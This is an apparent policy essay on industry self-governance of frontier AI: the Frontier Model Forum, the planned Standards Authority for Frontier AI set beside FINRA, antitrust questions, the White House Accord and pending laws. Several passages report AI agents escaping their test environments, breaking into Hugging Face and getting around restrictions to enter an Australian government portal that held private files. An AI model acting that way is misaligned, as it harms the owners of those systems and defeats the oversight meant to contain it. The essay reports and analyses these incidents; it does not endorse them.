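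In the European Union, by contrast, companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires these companies to use "state-of-the-art" safety frameworks and tests. The FMF's technical reports are an obvious place to look for what "state-of-the-art" means.

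But the code leaves the companies less room to define good practice for themselves:

- They must let independent outsiders test their models, with exceptions such as a model similar to one already shown to be safe.
- They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it.
- They must assess the risks of harmful manipulation and of losing control of a model, as well as the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks on which the FMF concentrates.

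The EU's code also mentions a report by RAND, a research organisation, as an example of guidance on protecting models from theft. Regulators can evidently draw on expert advice without relying on a body that the companies run. The code is a reason not to exaggerate the FMF's influence so far.

Still, the people with the most to lose have no part in the FMF's decisions. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Someone killed in an attack planned with a model's help may never have used an AI product. The FMF's board members may care a great deal about that person, but their job is to represent their companies.

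### Capture, delay and smaller companies

Critics worry that the FMF and similar efforts will lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence over its regulation makes the rules serve the industry first. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a paper on public comments to regulators, cites two studies of the problem. Wei and colleagues (2024) examined how AI companies "fine-tune" policy, and Yew and Judge (2025) wrote about companies using the idea of AI safety against regulatory oversight.

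Capture can happen without bad faith. Companies hold much of the expertise, so officials ask them for advice, and the same specialists move between companies, universities and government. Ziosi and colleagues disclosed such moves in their own report. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, to which SB 53 requires developers to send information. They all did their work on the report before they moved, but in a field this small it is hard to find people who know the subject and have never depended on the companies.

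*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests protections for private regulators licensed by the government. People who had recently worked for a leading AI company could not sit on a regulator's board, the law would cap the share of staff with industry experience, and employees might have to sell their shares in AI companies. The first rule would bar all six of the FMF's directors because they still work for its members. The FMF isn't applying to be a regulator, so this is no scandal, but it is a good reason for governments not to treat the FMF as a regulator.

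*Beyond Training* (2026) examines how well different kinds of institution could govern AI models while they are in use, rather than during training. It names the FMF as one of its examples of industry self-regulation, which it rates the weakest of four scenarios. Self-regulation receives the only three "blocks" ratings in the comparison, meaning that it stands in the way of those three measures. The measures need a trusted third party to verify companies' claims, which companies cannot do convincingly for one another.

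That result depends partly on how *Beyond Training* defines self-regulation, which covers only arrangements without an independent certifier. The paper accepts that companies could do better if they jointly set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors. It also gives self-regulation one advantage, in monitoring the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The paper therefore supports adding auditors to bodies like the FMF rather than abolishing them.

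One complaint is that companies use voluntary promises to persuade governments that a law can wait. When the Frontier Model Forum launched, Harrison Dupré raised a more general worry, that non-binding self-regulation was far from real government oversight. The founders' answer is in their launch announcement, which said that governments and industry agreed on the need for "appropriate guardrails" and offered to support government initiatives.

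SB 53 is some evidence for the founders' case. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to copy, and may have made the law easier to pass. But a law that copies existing practice will probably not demand much more than companies already do. According to ARI, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the bill does "a little, not enough". It is hard to tell whether a stronger law would have passed if the companies had promised nothing.

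The FMF's advice to governments has also leaned towards flexibility. In its issue brief of May 2026, it suggested that a developer might brief an agency on a new capability or early test results. These briefings could be informal, with both sides agreeing on what was useful to share. This could warn officials faster than a formal report, but a company that decides what is useful to share can also leave out whatever would embarrass it. The brief treats formal incident reporting as a separate activity, so the FMF was not arguing that informal briefings should replace it.

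Smaller developers have a more practical grievance, because those that cannot meet the FMF's admission criteria do not receive the warnings its members share. If one member finds a jailbreak that also works on a start-up's model, all six members could fix their own models while the start-up remained unknowingly exposed. The members would gain a safety advantage, and perhaps a commercial one.

The Frontier Model Forum responds that its published guidance is free to everyone. Its planned trial of wider information-sharing would help other frontier developers first, so a small company with an ordinary model might still have to wait for the information to become public.

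### What happened when civil society had a seat

The obvious remedy for these problems is to let outsiders join. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft tried this when they formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, and over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, including Human Rights Watch. Four of the FMF's six members had therefore already helped to create a much more open organisation.

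Access Now, a digital-rights group, joined the Partnership on AI about a year before resigning from it. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, the group said it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding companies to account, and warned that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards behind them.

In its resignation letter of October 2020, Access Now gave three main reasons for leaving:

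- Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the partnership.
- The partnership had not changed the attitudes of its member companies or led them to consult civil society systematically.
- Members disagreed so deeply that what they produced together was not useful to Access Now.

Members of the Partnership on AI disagreed deeply about facial recognition. Access Now wanted governments to ban uses of it that allow mass surveillance. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which were also members, had led or supported bans. Two other members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition. The partnership published an educational resource on the subject but took no position on whether anyone should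 use the technology.

Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, replied through VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. She said some companies had already made small changes, and that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a competition to detect deepfakes. She also said the partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those problems, but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the partnership chose its subjects case by case, based on where it could have the most impact.

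Her point about time was fair, since few organisations change their members' behaviour in two years. But a competition to detect deepfakes didn't require Facebook or Microsoft to give up anything, and outsiders couldn't check the other examples without the companies' names. The partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Access Now might have been asking for too much, because no organisation that works by consensus would support a ban while sellers of the product were members.

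The partnership was of some use to civil society. Access Now said it had learned from the other members, and VentureBeat reported that the partnership had opposed the use of algorithms to decide which defendants to hold before trial. No major member's business seems to have depended on those algorithms, which may have made agreement easier.

When the FMF launched, its founders praised the Partnership on AI's "vital contributions" and said they wanted to support it. They did not copy its membership, and Access Now's experience partly excuses that choice. Human rights groups and AI developers might never have agreed on how to rate a jailbreak. The FMF can publish detailed technical advice quickly because its members want similar things.

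But outsiders can question the companies without agreeing with them. Agreement is needed only if outsiders help to write the advice. The FMF could appoint a small panel with the right to see its governing documents, ask whether members have kept their commitments and publish its own conclusions, including any disagreements, without anyone's consent. The companies would keep all their votes.

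## Would the standards authority planned in 2026 be more accountable?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning, would probably be a little more accountable than the FMF, because outsiders could judge its members against written standards. It would be much less accountable than its model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), because FINRA polices US brokerage firms under government supervision, which the three companies plan to do without. In early December 2026 there was no good evidence that SAFA had launched.

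### Why the companies wanted another body

The FMF gives advice and passes warnings between its members, but it does not test their models before release or require anyone to follow its guidance. These gaps mattered more after the summer of 2026, when AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission.

In July, during a security test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. According to *AI Round-Up* (2026), the law firm Fladgate's summary of September's news, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. All four companies belong to the FMF.

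According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), an OpenAI prototype got around its restrictions in June and entered a section of an Australian government health statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. The FMF's agreement covers warnings among its members, so it did not help the Australian government, but a body with rules on reporting incidents might have.

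Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July. He wanted the United States to back an organisation that would test the most powerful models before release, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the work would need expert staff and a lot of computing power.

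The companies also wanted federal oversight at first, and the White House drafted an executive order. Stan (2026) reported that the draft stalled because too few people in the Trump administration supported it (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). On the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, 李 (2026) blamed public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). Both explanations may be true. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

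On this account, a body without government oversight was the companies' second choice. That counts in their favour, but the account comes from unnamed people who may well be close to the companies.

### What is known about SAFA, and from whom

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nearly everything else comes from The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter as saying the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Many outlets repeated the story, but this does not add to the evidence, and Stan noted that The Next Web had not verified it.

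As 李 relayed the plan, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out what the companies' existing voluntary commitments require in practice
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but industry insiders doubted that it had enough expertise or money. Some members of the group wanted tests in addition to CAISI's but had not settled who would do what. The doubts may be justified, but Congress could also address them by giving CAISI a larger budget.

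Membership was undecided too. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open-source models, but SAFA might cover them later if their models became powerful enough. SAFA would write the test for that, so the three founders could influence which competitors faced the extra work.

SAFA might also overlap with other efforts to write standards. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI backed Appia, a project to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use, and called for a stronger CAISI. The reports don't explain how SAFA would fit with either.

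The candidates for its senior jobs are reportedly Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI in the White House; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science and technology office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar about the chief executive's job, while 李 reported that the group had not formally contacted some of the people on its list, without naming them.

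The two possible scientific advisers know the subject well but have ties to the field that SAFA would oversee. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and might itself want certification as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. SAFA could manage these conflicts by keeping advisers out of decisions that affect their own organisations, but it would need a rule requiring this.

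In October a news aggregator claimed, probably wrongly, that SAFA had formally launched. The companies do not appear to have announced a charter, a board or a chief executive. The White House's account of a meeting on 3 December, at which companies discussed hiring auditors, did not mention SAFA either, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies may have registered an organisation quietly, but it would not be surprising if they had yet to launch one, because the plan was still within its original timetable.

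### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees. Federal law gives it powers that a voluntary body lacks, and nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA must also submit its rule changes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC usually publishes a proposal for comment and then approves or rejects it, though minor changes can take effect at once.

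Suppose a firm's brokers put retired customers into risky funds because those funds pay higher commissions:

1. FINRA's examiners find the pattern in the firm's records, which the firm must hand over.
2. FINRA files a complaint, and a hearing panel decides whether the firm broke the rules.
3. If it did, FINRA can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. It can also bar individual brokers from the industry.
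4. The firm can appeal to FINRA's own appeals council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

Expulsion is a serious threat because an expelled firm generally can't go on dealing with the public. A federal appeals court also treated it as serious in 2024, when it temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision.

Firms have some say in how FINRA runs, but they do not control it. Public governors, who cannot have significant ties to the brokerage business, must outnumber industry governors on the board. The SEC inspects FINRA and can remove a governor for misconduct. This makes FINRA accountable in Bovens's sense, because it must answer to a body that can impose consequences.

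None of this guarantees good results. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that staff had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed, approximately, but that the warnings had not led to a proper investigation. But there was a public inquiry into this failure, and another into the SEC, which had also missed the fraud.

### What SAFA would take from FINRA

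The table sets FINRA's main features beside what the reports contain about SAFA.

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Undecided, with no law to compel anyone |
| Approval of rules | SEC, usually after public comment | No government role |
| Checks on members | FINRA's own examiners, with a right to see records | Auditors whom SAFA certifies, and possibly its own tests |
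| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | Internal council, SEC and federal courts | Nothing reported |
| Board | More public governors than industry governors | Composition not reported |
| Money | Mostly members' fees | Mostly industry, under Hassabis's proposal |

Reliance on industry money and the job of writing standards are the only features SAFA clearly shares with FINRA. Nobody has published the full design, so the companies may still add public board members, appeals or penalties, all of which they could do without a law. Only Congress can make membership compulsory or require government approval of the rules.

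The missing law matters most when a member disagrees with a decision. Suppose SAFA required an outside test of any model that could carry out serious cyberattacks, and a member released one without the test because a rival was about to launch. SAFA might fine the company, but the company could refuse to pay and leave. It would keep its model and its customers, whereas a brokerage firm that did the same to FINRA would lose its business.

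SAFA could gain some power indirectly. Business customers might buy only from certified developers, insurers might charge uncertified ones more, and governments might require certification in their contracts. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they use industry best practice, and SAFA's standards would be a more obvious source of best practice than the FMF's advice. These routes would make SAFA's decisions more important without giving the public a right to question them.

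Even so, SAFA could improve on the FMF, whose board does not publicly assess whether members follow its guidance. If SAFA published its standards, required certified auditors to report against them, and published the results, anyone could see which company had failed and what it did next. The reports don't say whether SAFA would publish the results.

### The competition-law dispute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that the US government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between rivals, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, however, described AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them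 coordinate a slowdown.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk about it.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In business, a moat protects an established company from competitors. Ferguson thought new rules would keep smaller companies out while the exemption let the large ones cooperate. He said this was his personal opinion, but it mattered because the FTC enforces competition law.

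The Justice Department, which also enforces antitrust law, was more encouraging. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, the head of the department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Two former Biden administration officials largely agreed. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that no law contains an AI exemption, and Jonathan Kanter, who headed the antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work did not need one.

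Woodward referred to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity in which the two agencies advised companies that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break the law, unlike sharing prices, costs or business plans. The analysis on Mondaq applies this distinction to AI. Companies can exchange details of a vulnerability or a method of attack fairly safely, but they take a much greater risk if they discuss when to release models, how much to spend on training or how fast to improve.

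SAFA would fall somewhere between the two. Its incident-reporting rules resemble the cybersecurity case, as would a published test that any developer could use. A rule that no one may release a model until it passes the test would affect when models are released. That rule could be lawful if the test had a good safety reason and outsiders could pass it on equal terms.

The Justice Department could give the companies more certainty by updating its guidance. A company can also request a business review, in which it describes a plan in advance and asks whether the department intends to challenge it. Neither would bind private parties, so a start-up that SAFA refused to certify could still sue.

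The history of American stock exchanges suggests that government oversight would help SAFA. In 1963 the US Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their direct telephone lines to a Dallas dealer without telling him why. The SEC had no power to review that decision, so antitrust law applied in full. In 1975 the court held that exchanges could fix commissions without violating antitrust law, partly because the SEC supervised commissions. By launching without a regulator, SAFA would avoid government control but lack the best protection against antitrust claims over its binding rules.

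Hassabis's original proposal, with its US backing, might therefore have been safer for the companies as well as more accountable. Ferguson's objection would still apply, since a public regulator can also shield incumbents from competition if they write its rules.

### Who supports the idea, and who objects

Supporters mainly cite expertise and speed. The companies know their models best, can pay people who might otherwise work for them, and can revise a test within weeks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, although that is not the same as endorsing SAFA. Musk suggested that rival laboratories test one another's models before release.

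OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a smaller version of Musk's idea, according to Fladgate. Each would let the other probe its commercial models for weaknesses under a legally binding agreement. Rivals are good at finding faults and have a motive to look for them, but each may be lenient because the other will soon be examining its models. The agreement would cover only models already on sale, so it could not prevent a dangerous release.

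Meta has opposed the plan more openly than any other large developer. ETV Bharat reported that Meta thinks no private or public body should govern AI, and that each company should make sure its own products are safe. Zuckerberg argued that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

Making each company responsible for its own safety has some merit. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its leading model, because the model had failed the company's internal safety standards. No outside body forced this decision. This approach also avoids the danger that three large companies will set terms for everybody else. But the Australian government was not OpenAI's customer, so it could not protect itself by choosing a more careful supplier. OpenAI took about three months to tell the government what had happened.

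Meta belongs to the FMF and has a permanent seat on GIFCT's board, so it accepts joint bodies in other settings. It may find these two easier to accept because neither can stop Meta from releasing a product.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules. His company would benefit if SAFA failed, and SAFA's founders might benefit if it succeeded. But his questions about who writes the rules and who may take part are good ones, and the working group had not answered them by September. Developers of open-source models have the same worry, since they may have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

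Other critics doubt that companies should do this job at all. Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI. According to 李, a person who had worked on the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution without solving the problem. The FMF's missing advisory board partly supports that remark.

### The White House Accord

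On 29 September, Trump signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The voluntary accord is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, and calls for companies to follow safety protocols and monitor their own work. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

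The Accord covers Meta, which SAFA would at first leave out. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the FMF, did not sign.

At their meeting on 3 December, officials and the signatories added some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company should:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models
- announce how it will introduce controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter

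The companies should have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also said they would "aim" to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by then.

The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, because by January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But the companies will probably hire auditors before SAFA or anyone else has certified any. Each company can choose its own auditor, agree the terms and replace one who asks too many difficult questions. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that both internal teams and hired evaluators could face undue pressure.

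American accountants had a similar problem. Their profession largely policed itself until the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2002 Congress created a board, under the SEC, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. SAFA's plan to certify auditors would address part of the same problem, but the certifier would belong to the companies being audited.

When reporters asked how it would monitor the Accord, the White House did not explain. Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser who now helps run the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the Biden-era voluntary commitments had included specific guidelines on testing and transparency reports. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called the Accord "no substitute for hard law".

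Outside the Accord, governments have some power over the companies. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers. Ferguson also sits on Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force", the task force that met the companies in December, so he is helping to run a voluntary agreement with companies that his agency is investigating. This could make the agreement harder to ignore or the investigation easier to settle quietly.

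### Laws that could overtake SAFA

Several states already have laws, which Tam summarised for businesses in *United States*. The table compares these laws with the voluntary arrangements and the proposals in Congress.

| Check | Legally binding? | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | From 31 December 2026 |
| SAFA | No | Auditors whom SAFA certifies | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
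| California and New York laws | Yes | State officials | January 2026 and January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Yes | Independent auditors, every year | From 2028 |
| Three main bills in Congress | Yes, if passed | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Not law |

Illinois comes closest to making independent audits routine, but the first are more than a year away, and someone still has to decide who is qualified to do them. If SAFA has certified a group of auditors by 2028, Illinois companies and officials may use its list, and the companies' choice of auditors would then affect a compulsory system.

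California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered experts to recommend ways to strengthen the state's law. Australia went further on 10 November, announcing a new regulator, compulsory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models. American companies that want to operate there would have to comply, whatever SAFA decided.

Three bills in Congress would create a stronger check than any of these. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. The SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each set up a regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR goes furthest, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER would leave more of the details open. An earlier draft, the Great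 American AI Act of June 2026, would have required outside audits but overridden some state laws, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and could veto a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

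If a bill passed, SAFA could still be useful. It could supply the tests, incident forms and qualified auditors that the new regulator would need, and the regulator could approve or reject them, much as the SEC does with FINRA's rules. The companies would then have something close to the federally backed body that Hassabis proposed in July. The regulator would need enough expert staff of its own to tell when a standard served the companies better than the public.
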